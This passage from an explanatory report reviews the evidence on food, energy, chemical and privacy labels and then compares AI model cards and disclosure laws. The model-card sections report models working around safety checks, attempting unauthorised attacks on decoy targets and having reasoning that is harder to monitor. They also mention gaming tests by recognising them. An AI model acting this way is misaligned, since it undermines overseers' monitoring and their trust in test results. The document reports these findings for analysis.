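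Pooled studies report larger effects than the French trial. In *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, and traffic lights by 1.5. If half of shoppers would have chosen the healthier product anyway, warnings would raise that share to 78%. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, which models obesity in England, also relies on a pooled analysis to assume that warnings cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 12.9% and traffic lights by 6.5%, and that neither effect fades. The French trial did not include warning labels, so it can't rule out the figure for them, but anyone using such a model should also run it with effects a tenth as large.

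Calorie labels have a longer record in restaurants and canteens. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. With labels, people chose 11 kcal less in a 600 kcal meal, a cut of 1.8%, and the reviewers had high certainty in this finding. People also seemed to eat 35 kcal less, but most of that evidence comes from short laboratory studies and the reviewers had little confidence in it. Someone who ate one labelled meal a day and saved 11 kcal each time would save about 4,000 kcal in a year, roughly two days' food. The reviewers still think such small reductions could matter across a whole population.

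The effect may also shrink over time. *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks* describes an American fast-food chain where customers ordered 60 kcal less per transaction just after calorie labels appeared, but only 23 kcal less in the following year.

### Chile's warning labels

Neither the French trial nor the Cochrane review measured how manufacturers responded, so both may understate the total effect of labels. Chile offers the best evidence on both shoppers and manufacturers. Since June 2016 it has required black octagons on packaged food that exceeds set limits, which became stricter in 2018 and 2019. The same law banned sales of labelled products in schools and restricted advertising to children, and in 2018 it banned advertisements for labelled products from daytime television. The effect of the octagons alone is therefore unknown. The law also covered the whole country at once, so researchers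 have no unaffected Chileans to compare against and must estimate what people would have bought without it.

*Estimating the dietary and health impact of implementing front-of-pack nutrition labeling*, a study of Canada, draws on the first evaluation of the Chilean law, which followed 2,381 households. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, used the purchases of about 524,000 regular Walmart customers. Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, compared the purchases of 2,844 households with a projection of the trend before the law. Their estimates of the change in what people bought were:

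| Study | Data up to | Sugar | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | December 2017 | −10.2% | −3.5% |
| Barahona and colleagues | March 2018 | −9% per dollar spent | −6% per dollar spent |
| Taillie and colleagues, first phase | June 2018 | −17.6% | −8.8% |
| Taillie and colleagues, second phase | June 2019 | −20.2% | −8.3% |

Taillie and colleagues' first figure for sugar is much higher than the first evaluation's, although both used household panels and covered many of the same months. A likely reason is that the first evaluation used data from 2015 onwards, while Taillie and colleagues projected a trend that began in July 2013. Some of their results changed when they shortened that period. About 9 or 10% is the more cautious estimate for sugar, and it is still several times the improvement in the French supermarkets.

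Drinks accounted for most of the fall in calories. By the second phase, Chileans were buying 24.5% fewer calories in drinks than expected from the trend, but only 3.8% fewer in food. They also bought more sugar in products below the limits, which offset part of the reduction. Poorer and richer households changed their total calorie purchases by similar amounts. That is encouraging, because less educated Americans had been worse at using the Nutrition Facts panel.

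Barahona and colleagues found that the octagons led shoppers to switch products within a category but caused almost no switching between categories, such as from cereal to eggs. Sales of labelled products fell relative to unlabelled ones by about 26% for cereals and 10% for soft drinks, while cereal's share of spending on breakfast foods stayed at 9.9%.

Prior beliefs probably explain much of that difference. Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, to guess the sugar or calorie content of products. The guesses matched the true values closely for soft drinks (a correlation of 0.94) but poorly for cereals (0.23). Shoppers already know that ordinary cola is high in sugar, so they learn nothing new from an octagon on the can. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (2023), Barahona, Otero and Otero found that cereals people had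 wrongly thought low in sugar and calories lost 40% of their demand, relative to unlabelled products, once they carried an octagon. Demand for cereals that people already thought were high in sugar and calories fell only slightly and temporarily.

A label also doesn't help shoppers choose if every option has it or none does. In the Walmart data, 59% of spending went to categories like this, such as sweets, where nearly everything has an octagon. A limit that looks sensible for food in general can therefore be useless for most of the choices shoppers make.

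### When manufacturers change the recipe

Chilean manufacturers changed many products, but the number varied by type of food. Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, photographed the labels of best-selling products in Santiago supermarkets and compared every product with the law's final limits. The share over at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 63.4% in 2017, 54.5% in 2019 and 52.5% in 2020. Among drinks and other liquids, it fell from 51.9% to 26.1%. Among solid foods, the share high in sodium fell from 41.9% to 28.6%, but the share high in calories stayed at about 46%.

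This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so it can't prove that the law caused the change. But the sugar figures in *Food Labeling Policies* are hard to explain otherwise. After the law, juices and other products clustered just under the sugar limit, which they had not done before. When the limit dropped, products moved down to the new one, mostly in categories where manufacturers could replace sugar cheaply.

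Nearly all the yogurts that had been over the first sugar limit fell below it, compared with fewer than one in ten of the cookies that had been over it. Yogurt makers can swap sugar for a cheap sweetener and keep the taste. In a cookie, sugar also provides bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. Makers were also more likely to change products that had been close to the limit.

The cereal study uses a model to estimate the value of this second route. Cereals became 11.5% less sugary, and consumers gained an estimated 70% more from the law than they would have if manufacturers had not changed their recipes or prices. The new recipes were more expensive to make, and the prices of unlabelled cereals rose by 5.5% relative to labelled ones.

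The model also implies that the government should set the limit where it best separates products if it wants to inform shoppers, but lower if it wants to push manufacturers to improve them. In the model, the lower limit reduced sugar intake by a further 38% and raised consumers' gains by 20%. A published pass mark for AI models would create a similar incentive to just barely pass. Cereal makers could meet the limit only by removing sugar, which was the purpose of the law, but AI developers might train a model to do well on the test without making it any safer.

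Evidence from other countries is patchy. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* covers 39 studies of how manufacturers responded to front-of-pack labels, but the studies span only ten countries, and 21 of them evaluated Australia and New Zealand.

### What energy labels add to the price tag

Efficient appliances cost less to run, so an energy label should in theory matter to any buyer who wants to save money. To test whether labels lead people to weigh running costs properly, Richard Newell and Juha Siikamäki's *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior* (2014) asked American homeowners to choose between water heaters with different versions of a label. Simple information about the money saved did the most to guide people towards cost-effective choices. Figures for physical energy use and carbon dioxide emissions added less.

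Better information doesn't always lead people to buy more efficient machines. The yellow EnergyGuide label on American appliances estimates running costs from national averages, although electricity prices and the need for cooling vary widely between states. In *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (2016), Lucas Davis and Gilbert Metcalf ran an online experiment in which some people saw costs for their own state instead. This group invested about as much in efficiency overall as people who saw the national label, but those in states with high prices and heavy use invested more, and those in states where efficiency pays off slowly invested less. Counting only sales of efficient models would have missed this improvement.

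These were hypothetical purchases, like those in Heinzle and Wüstenhagen's television survey. Hunt Allcott and Richard Sweeney studied real water heater sales with a large American retailer in *The Role of Sales Agents in Information Disclosure* (2017). Information about energy savings had no detectable effect by itself, and sales staff gave it mainly to customers who already seemed interested. Staff bonuses alone had no detectable effect either, but combining them with a large customer rebate substantially raised the market share of efficient models. This result fits CLASP's observation that A-rated appliances sold best in countries with rebates, and it suggests that labels have more effect when a subsidy depends on them.

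Manufacturers respond to energy classes too, as the European washing machines showed. But minimum standards and ordinary technical progress also improved products over the same period, so we can't tell from the market's improvement alone how much of it the label caused.

### Chemical labels and accidents

The best-known figures for chemical labels are forecasts. When OSHA adopted the GHS in 2012, it estimated that the change would prevent 43 deaths and 585 injuries and illnesses a year. It also expected the change to cost about $201 million a year and to save safety managers and logistics staff time worth about $475 million a year. By these estimates, the rule would pay for itself even if it prevented no accidents.

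The health figures are based on the assumption that the new labels and data sheets would prevent about 1% of the harm that workplace chemicals still caused under the old rule. That is a cautious guess, so the published benefits of the GHS are not evidence that hazard labels prevent accidents.

The researchers who tested workers on hazard symbols did not count accidents, which would be difficult to link to labels. Serious accidents are rare at any single workplace, diseases from long exposure can take decades to appear, and employers often introduce new labels together with new training. Countries adopted the GHS in different years, so researchers could in principle compare injury rates before and after adoption, but only where injury reporting is good and consistent.

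### Does mandated disclosure work?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure, which requires companies to give people information before they make a choice, is mostly misguided and regularly fails. Lawmakers like it because it seems cheap and provokes little opposition. Each notice looks reasonable on its own, but together they are far more than anyone can read. Many people lack the literacy or arithmetic to use them, and many would rather get advice than study the facts and decide for themselves. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler notices can solve this, because shortening a notice doesn't make the choice less complicated. They also argue that ineffective disclosure can do harm, since lawmakers may pass it in place of rules that would work.

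Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic, but only under certain conditions. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they argue that disclosure works when the information becomes part of the ordinary decisions of both its users and the companies that disclose it. People must receive information they care about when they can act on it, and enough of them must change their choices as a result. The company must then notice the change and have a reason to improve.

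The evidence on buyers mostly supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider. Levy and Fein found that many people struggle with the arithmetic on labels. Calorie labels save only a few calories a meal, and information alone did not increase sales of efficient water heaters. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about the number of notices also describes Proposition 65 well. They are less convincing on simplification. Nutri-Score helped most shoppers rank products correctly, and the octagons cut demand for some cereals by 40%, so a simple mark can change choices when it tells people something they didn't know.

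Reformulation by Chile's manufacturers is the biggest difficulty for Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view, because it doesn't require most people to read anything. They could reply that a warning no company wants on its package is close to a product standard, and that Chile also added advertising and school bans. But companies could keep their recipes if they accepted the octagonal warning, so the label gave them an incentive to reformulate that a notice in small print would not have given them.

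Fung, Graham and Weil's account fits the uneven results better. Buyers did not respond to labels on soft drinks because they already knew about the sugar, and makers did not reformulate cookies because the recipe was hard to change. But an account with so many conditions can explain almost any result afterwards, so it is of little use unless someone checks the conditions in advance. The Chilean research suggests that, before printing a label, a regulator can survey people to see whether they are wrong about the product and ask engineers what an improvement would cost. Both checks would work for AI disclosures too, starting with whether customers already know which models are unreliable at a given task.

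Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County, a favourite example of a successful label, may not have caused the fall in illness credited to them. The county began to require restaurants to display the grades in their windows in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Fung, Graham and Weil treated the grades as a model of effective disclosure, since diners saw an A, B or C at the door and restaurants had an obvious reason to clean up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the data with more years and more types of illness. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, and that illness then fell by similar amounts in neighbouring counties that had not changed their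 grading.

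## Who checks that a label is true?

Chilean yogurt makers removed sugar to escape the octagon. A company could also have escaped it by printing a false sugar figure, at almost no cost unless somebody measured the yogurt. There are four main ways to check a label:

| Method | Who produces the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | the manufacturer | a false figure reaches the shops unless someone looks for it |
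| Certification before sale | an independent laboratory and certifier | testing every model is expensive |
| Sampling after sale | an authority or certifier that takes products from shops | people have already bought the faulty products |
| Tests by rivals | a competing manufacturer | rivals look only where they stand to gain |

Most systems combine several methods. The American nutrition panel, for example, relies on manufacturers' own declarations and on sampling by the FDA. Energy Star offers the clearest comparison because it switched methods after a scandal.

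### The gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for products that use less energy than comparable models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined four years later. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models. The label helped companies sell to federal agencies, and buyers of many labelled appliances could claim tax credits or state rebates. Yet for most types of product, manufacturers could earn the label by sending in their own figures.

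*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star's approval process. GAO staff invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, without a call or visit from the programme, and could download the mark before they had any approved products. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2 and had not answered about the other 3 when the investigation ended.

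One approved product was a gasoline-powered clock radio the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". EPA officials thought probably nobody had read the description, because the online system flagged an application for review only if its figures looked unusual. An air cleaner received approval in 11 days, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

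The investigators claimed that their fake dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best model on Energy Star's list, so officials e-mailed to ask whether the number was right. The investigators said it was, sent no evidence and got the label.

Only 4 of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after they asked the industry's testing body and learned that it had never tested the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. But they approved the air cleaner after the company confirmed by e-mail that it met a safety standard, without asking the laboratory responsible for that standard.

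No consumer bought a fake product, but real companies saw two of the invented firms on the Energy Star website and asked to order from them. The sting showed that manufacturers could cheat, but it could not measure how many did. GAO did not test the programme's checks on products already in shops.

Officials pointed to those checks and to manufacturers, which sometimes test their rivals' products. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, DOE ordered LG to remove the label from some of them by January 2010, and the two went to court over the test method. Haier, whose competitors had also complained, agreed that month to repair four freezer models for free.

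### Outside testing and its price

After the sting, the EPA stopped approving products automatically and began to demand laboratory reports. Since January 2011, a new product can carry the Energy Star mark only after a recognized laboratory has tested it and an independent certifier has reviewed the results. Energy Star's *Third-Party Certification* sets out this rule, and the program counts more than 20 certifiers and 500 laboratories.

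Certifiers also test products after sale. According to Energy Star, they must test at least 10% of models in many categories. The EPA may choose up to half of a certifier's sample, and the certifier picks the rest at random. This mix is sensible because officials can target products they suspect, while the random picks show how common faults are.

The EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certifiers tested 1,218 models in 2023 and that 94% complied. The agency disqualified 74 models that year, including some that had failed earlier tests. Lighting products made up 45 of the disqualified models but only 132 of the year's tests. The EPA now watches companies more closely if their bulbs come from manufacturers with high failure rates.

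GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports what companies thought of the change. Some manufacturers were considering using the label less because of the cost of certification. Others objected that they needed the label to sell in many markets, but if the EPA took it away, their only independent appeal was to a court. GAO recommended that the EPA consider creating an independent review process, and the EPA neither agreed nor disagreed. These views came from a small set of interviews, so they don't show how widespread the complaints were.

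Energy Star's management is still changing. The EPA and DOE have finalized a transition plan for the programme, according to *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026).

### Self-declaration in Europe

The EU's energy label is compulsory, but manufacturers test most products themselves, and only boilers need outside certification. National authorities are supposed to catch false figures. A laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model, so testing all of the roughly two million models in the EU's register would cost €2 billion to €20 billion. Inspectors therefore mostly check documents. Germany inspected 73,000 products in 2024 but sent few to a laboratory.

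The European Commission reported in 2026 that authorities from 24 countries had sent 265 products to laboratories, and 43% had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance. The inspectors had picked products they expected to fail, so the figure is a poor guide to the average appliance. For the same reason, comparing it with Energy Star's 6% failure rate doesn't show that certification before sale is seven times better. A random sample in the EU would allow a fairer comparison.

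False labels hurt honest manufacturers, who lose sales to companies with better-looking false figures, and buyers, who pay for extra electricity. Non-compliance cuts the savings from EU efficiency rules by an estimated 10% or more, according to CORDIS's *Support for a Member States’ concerted market surveillance action*, a project summary in the EU's research database. Enforcement also varies by country. The Commission opened proceedings against Portugal and Romania in 2025 because neither had reported any in-depth checks for 2023. Its latest plans would make it easier for authorities to act against non-compliant imports, according to de Briant's *EU announces plans to make energy labeling more digital, flexible* (2026).

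### Dyson and the empty dust container

A label can mislead even when every manufacturer reports its results honestly. In 2013 the Commission decided that laboratories should test vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, objected that cleaners with bags perform worse as the bag fills, so the test made its competitors look better than they were in people's homes.

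EU law required the label to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use". The Commission nevertheless defended testing with an empty container, which was less realistic. It argued that, according to studies by the European standards body Cenelec, only this test gave results that laboratories could compare.

Dyson lost its first case in 2015, but two years later the Court of Justice sent it back with an interpretation of the law that favoured the company. The General Court of the EU applied that interpretation in *Dyson v Commission* (2018), which meant that laboratories had to test with the container filled to some level and the results had to be scientifically valid and accurate. The Commission's test failed the first condition, so the judges did not need to consider the second. They added that if no test with a filled container was reliable enough, the Commission could have asked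 legislators to change the law.

The judges annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on the same method. Shoppers therefore lost the label, and the Commission was still preparing a replacement in June 2026, almost eight years later.

Dyson said the label had reduced its sales and raised its engineering and research costs. It claimed €176.1 million in damages but got nothing. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, one of its advisers, an advocate general, had proposed setting aside the ruling against the claim, but the judges still rejected the claim. The court's *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024) explains that the Commission had broken the law, but the breach was not serious enough for compensation because the rule was hard to interpret and the technical problem was complex.

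Later work suggests that a test can be both realistic and repeatable. Laboratories that compared their results found a test with a partly filled container acceptable, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023), a discussion draft. On carpets, cleaners picked up only 1.4 percentage points less dust on average than with an empty container. A few bagged models could still have lost much more than the rest, so the average doesn't prove Dyson wrong. The draft label leaves out cleaning performance, so a buyer could see how much electricity a machine uses but not how well it cleans.

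### Tolerances and rounding

Inspectors need tolerances because two laboratories rarely measure exactly the same value and no two products are identical. But tolerances can be wide enough to reverse a comparison. The frozen lasagna may legally contain 1,020 mg of sodium although its panel shows 850 mg. If it does, and a rival brand prints 950 mg and contains that amount, a shopper who wants less salt will choose the saltier lasagna, although both companies have followed the rules.

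The same happens with energy classes. The EU allows a 10 percent tolerance, so the fridge-freezer with a declared consumption of 157 kWh a year could use up to 173 kWh, as much as a class D model, and still pass its first test with a class C label.

A company that knows the tolerance can print figures that make its product look better by almost the full amount allowed. Authorities could detect this by looking at many test results together. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the printed figures, so a manufacturer whose products always test slightly worse than their labels is probably using the tolerance on purpose.

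Rounding can mislead readers in a way that laboratory tests would not catch. The half-gram rule that hides the fat in a cooking spray also applies to trans fat. When partially hydrogenated oil was common, someone who ate five servings of biscuits with 0.4 g of trans fat each took in 2 g from a package marked "0 g". The manufacturer had an incentive to choose a serving small enough to round to zero, and an inspector who tested the biscuits would have found the panel correct. Only a reader who knew to look for the oil in the ingredient list could have spotted the problem.

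### Errors in safety data sheets

Safety data sheets are harder to check than a fridge's energy label, because much of a sheet consists of judgments about published studies. UNITAR's consultation found gaps and contradictions in the sheets, some of which are easy to spot, such as a heading with nothing under it or a sheet and a label that list different hazards.

The GHS formula for mixtures also lets an inspector recalculate a product's toxicity from the ingredients' figures and see whether a warning is missing.

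The toxicity figures for the ingredients are much harder to challenge, because suppliers may choose among sound studies. Proving a supplier wrong would mean reviewing the toxicology, perhaps with new animal tests. For substances on the EU's binding list, inspectors only have to compare the safety data sheet with the listed class. Where no such list applies, an error may lead a worker to wear the wrong gloves and get hurt, and nobody may ever connect the injury to the sheet.

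### Privacy labels on apps

Software was the first field outside physical products to make wide use of labels modeled on those for food. Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a prototype privacy "nutrition label", a short table of what data a company collects and how it uses that data, meant to replace long privacy policies. Apple introduced its own version in 2020, which app developers fill in themselves.

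Google and Amazon followed Apple in requiring privacy labels in their app stores (Si, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *A Solution toward Transparent and Practical AI Regulation*). The stores have no common standard, and Apple's and Google's labels differ in structure and categories. By August 2022, 60% of apps in Apple's store and 44% in Google's had completed the label forms.

Si and colleagues examined 148 open-source AI apps outside those stores, taken from two websites that list AI tools. Only 18 had a privacy policy and only 2 had a privacy label. The researchers then built software that reads an app's code and documentation and fills in a label. Compared with labels prepared by hand, about four in five of the software's entries were correct, and it found 88% of the entries in the handmade labels. Developers' own privacy notices did significantly worse.

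Their result shows that developers leave out or misstate things that an outsider can find in the code. The researchers did not test Apple's labels, so the result doesn't show how accurate those are. The method also needs open code, which the researchers could use for only 148 of the 974 apps on the two websites. A checker can install a closed app and record what data it sends, but can't see what the company later does with that data on its own servers. A promise such as "we do not use this for advertising" is therefore much harder to verify than "we do not collect your location".

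An app can also change with every update, whereas a fridge stays much the same after it leaves the factory. An update may make a correct label false, so a check is valid only for the version the checker tested.

### What makes a claim checkable

A checker needs a test that gives the same answer in different laboratories. The test must resemble ordinary use, as the Dyson case shows, or an accurate result will mislead people. It should also be hard to game. GAO noted that Consumer Reports and DOE's inspector general had both warned before the sting that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Software developers could do the same if their products can recognize a test.

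Checkers also need access to the product that customers get, and they should choose the sample themselves. Energy Star's certifiers take products off the shelf, which guards against manufacturers sending their best units to the laboratory. For software, checkers may also need access to the code or the company's servers, which they can usually get only through a regulator or a contract.

Finally, somebody must have the power to punish a false claim. Rivals and researchers can find errors, but LG kept its label until DOE ordered it removed. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, so removing a label works best where companies can't sell without it. Companies' dependence on the label is also a reason to let them appeal to someone other than the body that disqualified them. AI developers who publish their own test results face few of these checks, much like the manufacturers who sent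 their own figures to Energy Star before 2010.

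## What do model cards tell readers, and can two of them be compared?

AI developers write their own model cards and mostly decide what goes into them. A fridge's energy label must include a line for electricity use, even if the maker prints a false number there, but an AI developer can often leave a topic out. Readers can therefore compare two models only where both developers covered the same topics and measured them in the same way.

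### The original card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They meant the card to be a short document with nine headings:

- Model details, such as the developer, version, date and licence
- Intended use, including uses the model is unsuited to
- Factors that might affect performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
- Metrics, meaning the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them
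- Evaluation data
- Training data
- Quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the factors above
- Ethical considerations
- Caveats and recommendations

The main idea was to break down results by factors. One sample card described software that detects smiles in photographs. The software wrongly classified older men as smiling more often than it did people in other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

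"Model Cards for Model Reporting" is less demanding about training data. It accepts that companies might be unable to describe the data fully and asks for a minimum, such as how the data was distributed across groups.

The model card format suits a model with a narrow purpose. A smile detector has a few plausible uses, and its developer can list the groups of people it might fail. A general-purpose model answers medical questions, writes software and operates other programs, so nobody can test it for every use and every group.

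### How the cards grew

Two cards from early September 2026 illustrate the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos is less restricted and available only to vetted customers. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

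Anthropic's card runs to more than 200 pages. The first results concern chemical and biological weapons, and the chapter on what the model does well starts on page 166. Other chapters cover hacking, harmful requests, the model's misbehaviour and its welfare, which Mitchell and colleagues had no reason to include. The card for Anthropic's previous version was longer, at 319 pages. In the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the reviewer admits to skipping parts of it.

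The sections on training data remain short. OpenAI says only that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, explains how its web crawler behaves, and says the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. A reader could not tell from either description which groups or languages the data represents well. For Anthropic's June models, *Behold Mythos!* also lists the size and architecture as undisclosed.

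Even where both cards cover a topic, the results may not be comparable:

| Topic | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | "Critical" for cybersecurity | "CB-1" for chemical and biological weapons |
| Misbehaviour in the company's own work | about 53% fewer serious flags than the previous model, in a simulation | workarounds of safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses |
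| ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems | no attacks on decoys planted outside the assigned task | hacking ability well above that of Claude Opus 5 |

The labels in the first row come from each company's own safety policy. OpenAI uses "Critical" for a model that, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic's CB-1 means a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The next level, CB-2, is for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. A reader can't tell whether Critical is worse than CB-1, because the two terms describe different dangers on different scales.

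The misbehaviour figures for Astra and Mythos can't be compared directly. OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, while Anthropic gives misbehaviour as a share of all monitored responses. Even if Astra misbehaves half as often as its predecessor, it could misbehave more or less often than Mythos.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used ExploitGym, but for different purposes. Anthropic measured how well its model hacks. OpenAI chose the hardest problems and checked whether its model would attack an easier target without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, made a serious attempt to do so in 55.4% of cases, and Astra in none.

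Both companies publish unflattering results. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor for misconduct than its predecessor's, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. These comparisons with earlier models help readers decide whether to upgrade, but not which company to choose.

Cards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September, and corrected some of its health scores 19 days after publication because the tests had been set up wrongly. Anthropic announced its next version on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so both September cards described the newest version for less than eleven weeks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) concentrated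 on what was new, having already read many such cards.

### One medical test with two rankings

The September cards do share one test that allows a direct comparison, HealthBench Professional. It consists of 525 conversations written by doctors, covering clinical advice, paperwork and research. Another AI model grades each answer against a list of criteria.

Long answers have an advantage because they can meet more criteria, even if a busy doctor would prefer a shorter one. OpenAI therefore reports a score adjusted for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and every 500 characters above that cost 1.47 points:

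adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty is 1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500, or about 3.5 points. Anthropic published both scores too:

| | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.2 | 62.1 |

Fable leads Astra by 6 points on the raw score but trails by 2.6 after the adjustment for length. Its penalty of 12.1 points implies an average answer of about 6,100 characters, nearly twice as long as Astra's. Which model is better depends on whether the reader wants fuller or quicker answers, much as Nutri-Score and traffic-light labels suit different shoppers.

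Each company first reports the score on which its own model wins. That may be a coincidence, since OpenAI had already reported length-adjusted scores in other recent cards. Anthropic deserves credit for applying a rival's formula and publishing the result even though its own model scored worse.

The 2.6-point difference could also come from the test conditions. Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, while OpenAI does not name a grader in its section on the test. When Anthropic's safety filters blocked Fable, an older Claude model answered instead.

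Fable leads on the older and broader HealthBench both in raw scores, by 66.7 to 56.9, and after the adjustment, by 60 to 58.3. But OpenAI thinks the best models are approaching the highest score that this test can reliably measure. It has already dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, because recent models did too well on them. Developers replace such tests when they please, so the same test may not appear in two successive cards. OpenAI also warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and data change.

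### Scoring what companies disclose

Another way to compare companies is to count what they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can build other products on. The index has 34 indicators about what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its distribution and use.

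The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three leaders (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

A high score means a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe, just as a cookie with a complete nutrition panel can still be mostly sugar. Every indicator counts for one point, so a company gains as much by reporting the water used in training as by letting outsiders reproduce its safety tests.

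The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has reversed, but three things changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions:

- They rewrote the indicators, adding more about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them.
- They scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.
- In 2024 all 14 companies sent in their own reports. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including the three with the lowest scores.

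The last change probably explains part of the 37-point fall in the score of Mistral, a French company in that group of six. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher in 2025. The two averages come from different scales, like an old A+++ and a new C on a fridge label.

There is stronger evidence of a decline when a company stops publishing facts it used to disclose. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

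The index can also prompt disclosure. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators after the researchers asked them for reports. Chile's cereal makers similarly changed their recipes to avoid an octagonal warning label, though publishing a fact is usually cheaper than changing a product.

Most companies reported test results, but they often explained their methods only briefly and published too little for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions.

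Overlap between a test and a model's training data matters because the model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen. If 100 of the questions and their answers were in its training data and it memorized them all, it gets those 100 right plus 240 of the other 400. Its score is 68%, and the 8 extra points are more than the raw gap between Astra and Fable on the medical test. A reader can't correct for this without knowing the overlap.

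### What the law requires

Several governments now require some of this information, though they ask for different things and show it to different readers:

| Rule | Main reader | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation | regulators and companies that build on the model | design, approximate size, training process, data, computing power, energy use |
| EU training-data summary | the public | types and main sources of training data |
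| California's SB 53 | the public | intended uses and restrictions; from the largest developers, also summaries of risk assessments |
| US federal purchasing guidance | the agency buying the model | a model, system or data card, an acceptable-use policy and user guidance |

The EU's AI Act has required documentation from providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, includes a Model Documentation Form that providers can fill in to comply. This form is the closest thing to a common model card in law. But it is meant for regulators, who get much of the information only if they ask, and for companies that use the model in their own products. The code encourages providers to publish the information but doesn't require it. Similarly, only officials can see the test measurements in the EU's energy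 register.

The training-data summary is public and follows a compulsory template. Developers must say whether they used public datasets, licensed material, scraped web pages, users' data or AI-generated text. For scraped pages, larger companies list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. This list helps a newspaper find out whether a developer copied its site, but it is less useful for finding out whether the training data included a particular test, because it doesn't show which pages the developer used.

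California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. AI21 Labs' 2024 figure was 6 × 10²³, about 1/170 of that threshold. A covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, including details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can put all this in an existing system card. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a missing report or a false statement about catastrophic risks.

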